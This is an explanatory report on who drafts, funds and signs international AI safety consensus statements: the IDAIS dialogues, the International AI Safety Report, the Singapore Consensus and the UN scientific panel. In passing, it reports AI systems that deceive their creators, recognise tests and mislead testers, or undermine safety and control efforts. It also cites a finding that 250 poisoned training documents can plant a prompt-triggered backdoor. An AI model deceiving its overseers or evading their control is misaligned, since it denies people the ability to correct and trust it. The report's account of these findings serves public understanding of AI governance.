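# Who drafts international scientific consensus statements on AI safety

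## What are these documents, and who gave them their authority?

Since late 2023, scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere have issued three series of documents on what they agree about in AI safety. Chinese and Western scientists sign a statement at the end of each invitation-only meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a long review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists technical problems that its contributors think researchers should tackle first. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has had a leading role in all three.

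The editions up to December 2026 are:

- IDAIS statements: Oxford (October 2023), Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026).
- The Report: an interim version (May 2024), the first full report (January 2025) and the second (February 2026).
- The Singapore Consensus: a first edition in 2025, after a meeting that April, and a second in July 2026, after a meeting in May.

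According to IDAIS, the first dialogue took place on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park over the next two days, and writers sometimes place the dialogue there. In his Noema essay *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels wrote that the scientists first met at Bletchley, although he co-founded the institute that hosted their Venice meeting. This mistake makes a private gathering look like part of an intergovernmental one. Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, whereas no minister asked for the Ditchley statement.

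The Report originated at the Bletchley summit. On 2 November 2023 the summit's chair announced, in the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), that the countries represented had agreed to support the Report and that the UK, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union gave their support, but the UK alone commissioned the work and undertook to set up the secretariat. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told delegates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the idea and that every country had committed to nominate experts.

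Singapore's government brought researchers together in 2025 and again in 2026 without needing a summit. The Singapore Conference on AI presented the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as building on Bengio's Report. IDAIS has no government backing. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a nonprofit, organises the dialogues without money from corporate AI labs. In *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the Packard Foundation lists grants of $450,000 for the dialogues.

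| | IDAIS statements | The Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it? | No government; four scientists convened the first meeting | The UK, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | Singapore's government, as organiser |
| Who pays or supplies staff? | Donors, through SAIF | The UK government, with staff from Mila, a Montréal research institute | Singapore's government, with staff from two outside organisations |
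| Who picks the authors? | The conveners and SAIF, by invitation | The Chair; governments nominate only an advisory panel | The organisers, with a 14-member steering committee |
| Who has the last word on the text? | The signatories | The Chair and the writing team | Lead writers and steering committee, so far as the credits show |
| May it recommend policy? | Yes, and it does | No | Research priorities only |
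| Whom does it bind? | No one | No one | No one |

Governments could not strike out text in either the first or the second report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) laid down the rules for the first, under which the Chair decided the scope, the membership of the writing group and the final wording. If the government nominees could not agree, the Chair settled the point, and anyone who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second report, say that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership, and that the Chair keeps ultimate responsibility.

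*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also separates research from policy less clearly than the table suggests. It describes itself as "not a policy document", but it sorts its priorities by policy area to help officials. It also argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, which is a mild policy recommendation.

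### What a name commits its owner to

An IDAIS signatory endorses the whole statement, including its recommendations. Everyone who signed in Venice, for example, endorsed a call for global safety research funds that would eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending. A scientist who agreed with everything except that figure had to accept it or not sign.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn at the front of the Report that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any supporting government. The writers share credit. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whom governments and international organisations nominate, gave "technical feedback only". Under the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, they must also share and promote the findings in their own countries, so a nominee may end up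 promoting conclusions that he or she argued against. The disclaimer also covers the Senior Advisers, prominent researchers who review drafts as individuals. It does not mention the companies and civil society groups that the acknowledgements list as reviewers of a draft.

The Singapore contributors take part as individuals, and their views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. This protects employers, because an engineer from Alibaba or OpenAI can be listed without committing the company to anything. Unlike the Report's disclaimer, this wording does not distance contributors from the text, but with more than 100 of them, some may not endorse every priority.

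Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing and is a Senior Adviser to the second Report. His signature suggests that he favours "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or never be built to do. But his advisory role shows only that he thought the exercise was worth his time, not that he holds any particular opinion.

### The climate panel and the UN panel

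Sunak's comparison with the IPCC fits the Report's aim but not its approval process, since no government has approved the Report line by line. At the IPCC, scientists assess the research and draft the reports. Member governments help frame the questions, review drafts, and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute its statements later.

The United Nations General Assembly has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution of 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General nominated 40 of them, with at most two from any one country. China and the United States have two each. The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial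 Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained over the Russian nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

At their first meeting, in March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs. They launched their first output in New York on 1 July 2026, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) goes well beyond the Report's subject, into human rights, child safety, culture and the uneven spread of computing power. It also covers loss of control, and the members write that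 there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse at every point, and their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

States had a say in who sits on the UN panel but not in what it writes, and the panel publishes its findings without UN review or approval.

### The argument over legitimacy

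Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, gives the most useful account of the trade-off between legitimacy and credibility, partly because he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. He argues that governments treat an institution as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and circumstances, while scientists earn credibility by being free to report what governments would rather not hear. Too much state involvement harms the science, but without any, policymakers ignore it. During the talks on the UN panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide its administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The split is understandable, since a country with few famous AI researchers is seldom invited to private dialogues but has a seat in a plenary.

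State ownership slows the process, however. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN panel's members cite an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times within one IPCC cycle. Bengio's team, which had no approval stage, published its interim report about six months after Bletchley, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the British-led effort with doing a great deal in a short time.

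State ownership also gives a document less authority if the countries that lead AI development do not take part. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the United States voted against the UN panel. The United States attended the 2023 Bletchley summit, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues do not name it among the countries with nominees on their 2026 advisory panel, which weakens the Report's mandate.

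The Report also depends on a single host. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) is about the UN panel, whose donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but its tests also apply to the Report. The paper calls for pooled funding, so that no one government's money can be tied to particular outputs, and a firewall between the scientists and any secretariat with its own policy mandate. The Report does worse than the UN panel on both. The UK government commissioned it and owns the copyright, and much of the secretariat sits inside that government's AI Security Institute. None of this is evidence that a British official ever changed a finding, and the writers' full discretion is a real safeguard. The more practical worry is that the Report will need a new host if the UK government loses interest.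 The Singapore Consensus depends on its own host in the same way.

IDAIS has neither problem, and its participants can say what they think should happen. Gardels sees this freedom as the whole point. He argues that companies and security establishments now drive AI development, and that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to push back. His model is the Pugwash conferences, meetings of Eastern and Western scientists that began in 1957 and that he credits with influencing several nuclear treaties. The Report could not have called for red lines, since its mandate rules out recommendations. Bengio himself seems to see this as a gap. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a panel discussion, he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson said that a layer of "policy options" is missing between the evidence and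 the law, and proposed that scientists lay out possible courses of action without choosing among them.

Calling the signatories disinterested is generous, though, since the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance both signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice. Self-selection is a more serious problem. The people who convene a dialogue choose whom to invite, which partly shapes the agreement, and an invitee who disagrees can decline to sign without the disagreement being recorded. Tucker and colleagues make a similar criticism of the UN panel, arguing that without an account of how the members chose their topics, readers cannot tell whether the prominence of catastrophic risk reflects a considered judgement or the panel's composition. The criticism applies more strongly to private dialogues, because the UN panel at least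 held an open call.

While the UN negotiations were still under way, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to balance rigour and legitimacy in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under their full text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an expert committee would draft the annual report, and an advisory council could revise and approve reports by a two-thirds vote. The IPCC approves reports by consensus, which lets a few determined delegations hold up a sentence, and a two-thirds rule would prevent this.

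Oweke reports that member states could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to devise its own procedures. Tucker and colleagues think the result is already a diluted text, and that no government is to blame for it. The panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, but they say its forty members published an agreement that smoothed over their differences. In February, Britain's delegate had urged the members to decide how they would handle differences of opinion and to make the procedure public. The Report had published such rules three months after Bletchley.

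## Who drafts and signs the IDAIS statements?

IDAIS sets out on its official page no such rules for its own statements, and neither it nor its hosts say who writes the first draft. More information is public about who started the dialogues, who pays for them and who signed the statements.

Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023. Bengio and Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Besides CHAI, the center's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, introduces FAR.AI, a nonprofit that incubates safety research,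 and the Ditchley Foundation, which holds private conversations across political divides. The release lists Fynn Heide as press contact, with a FAR.AI email address.

Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that first dialogue and then founded SAIF. Heide had studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta. SAIF began as a "fiscally sponsored" project, which means that FAR.AI served as its legal entity and received donations for it. FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, but to 2025 in its profile of *Fynn Heide*. The handover probably took months, since one donor paid SAIF directly in 2024 and FAR.AI announced the completed move in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two organizations remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave,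 sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

### Who pays for the dialogues?

SAIF's known donors are foundations and wealthy individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $580,000 to SAIF and $500,000 to IDAIS in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to him. Good Ventures lists two grants to SAIF, totaling $1,167,513, that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended. These grants and the Packard Foundation's $450,000 total about $2.7 million.

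The donor's side probably initiated Tallinn's $500,000 grant. The money came through a committee that makes grants on its own initiative and does not take applications, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page.

Refusing money from corporate AI labs avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the remaining money comes from a small group of donors. Tallinn also gave $311,000 in 2025 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London dialogue the next year, and $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. So one donor, much of whose giving goes to work on AI risk, has supported the organiser, a co-host and a convener's institute. There is no sign that Tallinn shaped any of the statements, but the funding will not reassure sceptics who think IDAIS overrates catastrophic risk.

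### How do participants agree on a text?

The invited participants hold technical and policy sessions, agree a statement within days and then present it to people in power. On the first day in Beijing, they discussed research and regulation and agreed the statement, according to IDAIS. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. In Venice, the sessions covered early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland, arrived on the second day. Robinson signed the statement, so at least one signatory seems to have missed the discussions it was based on.

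The Shanghai dialogue followed the same pattern, with meetings afterwards for officials and technology executives. Bengio took part remotely, according to *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

The most direct official account of the drafting is *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Tsinghua IIIS, the institute that Yao heads. It credits the assembled scientists and governance experts with drafting and signing the text over three days. That is hard to take literally, because the London statement runs to well over a thousand words, separates the safeguards for open and closed models, and draws on recent laboratory studies. The Beijing group had a single day. Somebody very likely arrived with a draft, and SAIF, which employs policy researchers, is the obvious candidate, but no public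 account confirms this.

The London text at least has a known original language. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English as the original and the Chinese as the official translation. The two do not quite match:

- **The stakes.** The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives". The Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
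- **Non-state actors.** The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation, whatever their motive.

The first mismatch looks like a translation error. The second matters a little more, because the Chinese wording clearly excludes a hacking group that works with a state's permission, while the English is ambiguous. Signatories who read different versions therefore endorsed slightly different claims.

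### What have the five statements asked for?

**Oxford, October 2023.** IDAIS dates the first dialogue to 31 October, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives 18–20 October. Perhaps the scientists met in mid-October and released their statement on the 31st, the eve of the Bletchley summit. The signatories called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. ETO AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* lists their main demands as mandatory registration and third-party audits for advanced models, immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe ones, and more spending on safety research by developers and governments. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, also records the statement as "enacted", which is misleading because a private group cannot enact anything.

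**Beijing, 10–11 March 2024.** The second group went from regulating advanced AI to forbidding some of it. Its five red lines rule out developing systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously;
- seek power;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- conduct cyberattacks;
- deceive their creators.

The rest of the statement deals with governance, evaluation and cooperation to keep developers from crossing those lines.

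The third dialogue, co-hosted by the Berggruen Institute, took place in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. Its signatories asked for international agreements and authorities to prepare for AI emergencies, a fuller set of safety guarantees from developers of advanced systems, and more money for safety and for research into verification, meaning ways to check the safety claims of developers and states. Futurism complained that the statement covered remedies at length but included little about the risks or how they might arise. That is fair to the Venice text on its own, although many of the same people had described dangers in detail in Beijing six months earlier. Futurism also noted that the statement left open whether the new bodies would belong to the United Nations, which is a more serious gap in a plan for institutions.

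**Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025.** SAIF's partners were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The signatories said, with examples, that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called on governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They called on the international community to set verifiable red lines for what AI may never do, with a body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called on researchers to build safety into systems from the start.

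The participants met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. They discussed the misuse of AI, particularly by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. They predicted that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and said some damage was now likely. They expected the same in biology, but later. They wrote that in two years leading systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

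The London statement makes the most detailed demands of the five. On cyberattacks, the signatories want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact and not just voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses first, and developers would check the identity of people using the most capable models. Governments would harden critical infrastructure and share threat information across borders.

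On biology, the signatories want mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and tiered oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so the signatories favour removing dangerous biological information from these models' training data. They admit this would slow the spread of such knowledge but not stop it.

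The statements have changed more since Beijing than their shared vocabulary suggests. In March 2024 the signatories wanted nobody to develop AI that could conduct cyberattacks. By the London statement of April 2026, they took such systems for granted and asked who should be allowed to use them, and when. The London text does not use the phrase "red lines", and it mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, only as a future danger for which the cyber problem is a warning. It also omits Shanghai's international body. Instead, the signatories asked the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, to build their own capacity to test models and to coordinate with each other. All four conveners signed in both Beijing and London. They may have decided that a ban had become unrealistic or that the cyber threat was more urgent, but the London text gives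 only the second reason.

### How many people signed?

Two sets of signatory lists cover the first four dialogues, and they differ. IDAIS tags each person with the statements they signed on an official page hosted by FAR.AI, but the Shanghai tags are incomplete. An archived copy of the separate IDAIS website has a full list for each of the four dialogues. The breakdown below uses the official tags for the first three dialogues and the archived list for Shanghai.

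| Dialogue | Official tags | Archived list | Researchers | Officials and policy experts | Company founders and staff | Organisers' staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 20 | 19 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 25 | 24 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Venice | 33 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Shanghai | Incomplete | 32 | 18 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The difference for Oxford and Beijing is McGurk, who is tagged for both meetings but missing from the archived lists. ITU's list for Oxford also has 19 names and omits him, so 19 people probably signed at the time. The difference for Venice is Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist. Zhang was certainly there, since IDAIS names him in its account of the meeting, and he was a convener, so his omission from the list was probably an oversight. The only evidence for Song is the tag.

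A clerical error is more likely than a withdrawn signature, because the published records contain other mistakes. The entry for one Beijing signatory, the investor Edward Tian, includes a stray error message from a browser extension, and Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* misdates the Oxford meeting to 2024. Zhou Bowen's absence from the Shanghai list is harder to explain. IDAIS names Zhou, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees, but the archived list omits him. Either he took part without signing, although his own laboratory co-hosted the meeting, or the list is incomplete.

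Tsinghua IIIS shows the list of signatories to the London statement only as an image and gives no total. The accompanying text names the four conveners and mentions many other researchers.

Sorting the names takes some judgement. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, also works for Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, also works for Anthropic, so both count as company staff. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises xAI and Scale AI but counts as a researcher because he runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The researchers also include legal and policy scholars and one doctoral student, Chen Xin. The officials and policy experts include Robinson and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

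Under any reasonable classification, only some of the signatories to each statement are "leading scientists". Of the 33 in Venice, six worked for SAIF, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, seven were officials or experts in policy and standards, and the other 20 were researchers and company scientists. Organisers often sign the petitions they circulate, and there is nothing improper in that, but their signatures are weak evidence of what independent scientists think.

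### Have the statements influenced governments?

IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. It does not name the officials, and their enthusiasm probably reflects some politeness toward the three Turing Award winners they had agreed to meet. IDAIS also reports meetings in Shanghai, but not how anyone there reacted.

ITU says that consensus statements from unofficial dialogues, including the first two IDAIS meetings, "have informed" later official negotiations, but it gives no example. Its footnote cites a paper on promising topics for dialogue between the United States and China. The paper is not independent evidence, because its first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for SAIF and signed the Venice statement.

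ITU also mentions the November 2024 agreement between the US and China that humans, not AI, will control the launch of nuclear weapons. The agreement sounds like a red line, but ITU does not connect it to the dialogues, and none of the five Beijing prohibitions is about nuclear command.

The signatures are better evidence of a route into government. Karine Perset, who signed in Oxford, runs the AI division of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice, as did Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Seven months later, Singapore hosted the meeting that led to the first Singapore Consensus. People who help run AI policy therefore knew the arguments well enough to sign the statements. But they may have been invited because they already held these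 views.

Signatories also have access to legislators, though that is far from changing policy. On 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London dialogue ended, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. According to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the speakers included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who signed in Beijing and Venice, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who signed in Oxford.

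None of these accounts identifies a law, treaty or negotiating text that draws on an IDAIS statement. Unofficial diplomacy works largely through private conversation, so an effect might leave little trace for years. Historians have had decades to study the Pugwash conferences, which Gardels presents as the model, whereas the dialogues are three years old.

Early signs are poor for the main request made in London, that the United States and China coordinate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 session where a White House adviser sent by the United States spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own AI capacity higher.

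## Who writes the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus?

IDAIS does not name its drafters, but the Report and the Singapore Consensus both credit their writers, and the credits show that few people do the writing. Thirty people wrote the first full edition of the Report. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes that edition as "written by 100 AI experts", but the total was 96, which includes the Chair, 32 Senior Advisers and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel as well as the 30 writers.

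### How does the Report's team work?

Bengio and colleagues outline how they produced the 2026 edition. The procedures that the UK government published in 2024, for the first report, fill in the secretariat's part. Put together, the steps are:

1. Bengio, as Chair, decides the scope and appoints the writers. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the previous edition, advised him during the planning.
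2. The writers draft the text. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, headed a team of 33, with three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider writing group of 24.
3. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. They are probably the 71 "informal reviewers" in the acknowledgements, who include the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika.
4. The Expert Advisory Panel, 24 Senior Advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations review a combined draft.
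5. The secretariat, which has nine people from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.
6. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate, and the Chair has the final say on wording.

Only the Chair and the writers may change the text, though others may comment. The secretariat's role is the least clear, because under the 2024 procedures it also advises the Chair on whom to appoint and on how to make the text suit policymakers. This gives British civil servants more contact with the draft than any other government's officials have. No company or government could insist on a change, but the UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is too strong, since it appears on a page that also thanks industry reviewers for their "valuable input".

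None of the 33 writers lists an AI developer as an employer. One, Nicole Wheeler, works for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the UK government funds. The team notes in the credits that Pascale Fung advised before joining Meta, and that Paul Christiano did so before joining the US AI Safety Institute.

The outside review is less independent than the long list of reviewers makes it seem, because five of the 30 civil society organisations on it each employ one of the writers. For example, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, was a chapter lead.

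Bengio has warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many of the writers he appointed work for nonprofits concerned with AI risk. But Sayash Kapoor, who wrote for both full editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser since 2024, are among the best-known critics of predictions of imminent superintelligence.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a page headed "Differing views" for panel members who wanted to record a dissent. The contents lists of the two full editions have no such page, so any dissent since then must be in the footnotes.

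### What has each edition found?

The same two pairs of people have led every edition. The writer counts below leave out the Chair and his advisers.

| Edition | Led by | Writers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Privitera and Mindermann | 17 | Experts disagree about whether progress will slow down or speed up. Methods for explaining a model's outputs are severely limited. |
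| First full report, January 2025 | Privitera and Mindermann | 30 | Models have become markedly better at programming and scientific reasoning. Many companies are investing in agents, which act with little supervision. |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Clare and Prunkl | 18 | New training methods, more than larger models, are driving progress. In experiments, some models recognise tests and mislead the testers. |
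| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Clare and Prunkl | 13 | Skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten tries. At least 12 companies have safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Clare and Prunkl | 33 | Testing before release has become less reliable. Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. |

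The key updates are short reports on what has changed since the last full edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained in the First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that AI now changes too quickly for one publication a year. The need for updates was clear before the first full report came out. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. In a note that the UK government published with the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently.

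The first update covered capabilities and risks. It reported that leading systems could complete software tasks over two hours long half the time, compared with 18-minute tasks a year earlier. The second, which the UK government published in November, covered safeguards. It included the finding that an attacker can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data.

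The series seems to have had no update since the February 2026 edition, so its most recent evidence is now at least ten months old.

The team narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. The 2026 edition still covers misuse, malfunctions, loss of control and the labour market, and adds a section on human autonomy.

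Bengio says the Report was narrowed because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because a narrower Report complements broader work such as that of the UN panel. The second reason was weak at the time. The Report came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), nine days before the General Assembly appointed the UN panel and five months before the panel published anything. That reason is stronger now because the panel has since taken up human rights and unequal access to computing power.

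The research gap between countries is probably the topic most worth restoring. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. A Report meant to win the support of those countries could reasonably cover the subject.

### Who sits on the Expert Advisory Panel?

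The procedures do not require a government's nominee to be a scientist. The panel has had a seat for each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley and for the European Union, the United Nations and, since the first full report, the OECD.

Most members are officials. The UK government's list of July 2025 has 31 names and two vacancies. Going by their job titles:

- 18 work for governments, public agencies or international organisations;
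- 7 work at universities or research institutes;
- 2 sit on expert bodies that advise the Dutch and Ukrainian governments;
- 2 are company executives, from Sony in Japan and LobsterTel in Mexico;
- 2 run AI organisations in Indonesia and Rwanda.

The seven researchers include Kyoung Mu Lee of Seoul National University, although the July list gives him the job title held by Nigeria's nominee, evidently by mistake.

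Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was China's nominee on every list from 2024 to July 2025. He counts as a researcher here, though his employer is a state institution. Australia's seat was vacant in July 2025. Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, filled it for the 2026 edition, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Singapore nominated Denise Wong, who helps run its media and technology regulator.

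When the UK announced the first panel, the technology blogger Stephen Arnold complained in *An International AI Panel* (2024) that academics and political "professionals" dominated it and that the American AI giants were missing. He also doubted that a panel could write reports as fast as AI was spreading.

He was right about who was on the panel, but it was sensible to leave the developers off. They know things about their models that nobody else does, but they also have a lot of money at stake in the Report's findings on risk. Having them review a draft captures most of the benefit of their knowledge without giving them a seat beside governments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have reviewed both full editions. OpenAI reviewed only the second, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI only the first. His point about speed has held up better, and the key updates only partly address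 it.

### Why is the United States missing from the 2026 panel?

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two years. The panel lists for the interim report and the first full report include Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, had replaced him by July 2025. The October and November updates still describe a panel from 30 countries. In February 2026, Bengio's team left the United States off its list of nominating countries, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on Bengio's website, gives the number of nations as 29. The United States therefore probably withdrew between November and February, unless the updates reused an old number.

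Bengio has said that the United States gave feedback on earlier versions of the Report but declined to sign the final one. Governments do not sign the Report, so this means the United States declined to be named as a supporter.

The American government does not appear to have explained the decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. A general retreat from international bodies seems more likely than an objection to the text, because the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

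The withdrawal had little effect on the text. Nine of the 33 writers work at American universities, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. However, nobody in Washington now has a panel member's duty to promote the findings.

### Who writes the Singapore Consensus?

Singapore's process is simpler. The organisers prepare a draft, invite about a hundred people to discuss it, and revise it.

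| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | Over 100, from 11 countries | Over 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | Expert Planning Committee of 8 | Steering Committee of 14 |
| Writing coordinators | Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper, Vanessa Wilfred and Lee Wan Sie | Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev (lead writers), with Imane Bello, Kwan Yee Ng, Wilfred and Erica Liaw |
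| Secretariat | None listed | 4 from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2 from Concordia AI, 1 from the Future of Life Institute |
| Publication | 8 May 2025 | July 2026 |

Denise Wong works at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator. Concordia AI is an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

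All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on for 2026: Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Dawn Song, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University and Tegan Maharaj of Mila. The six newcomers were:

- Andrew Yao;
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore;
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA;
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI;
- Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

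In 2025 the committee prepared a consultation draft that drew on the Report and 13 other research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the Singapore Conference on AI, all the participants then received the draft, and the organisers revised it several times after written and in-person comments. They published the result 12 days after the meeting. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues sent the committee and all the participants an updated version of the previous year's text, and again revised it several times.

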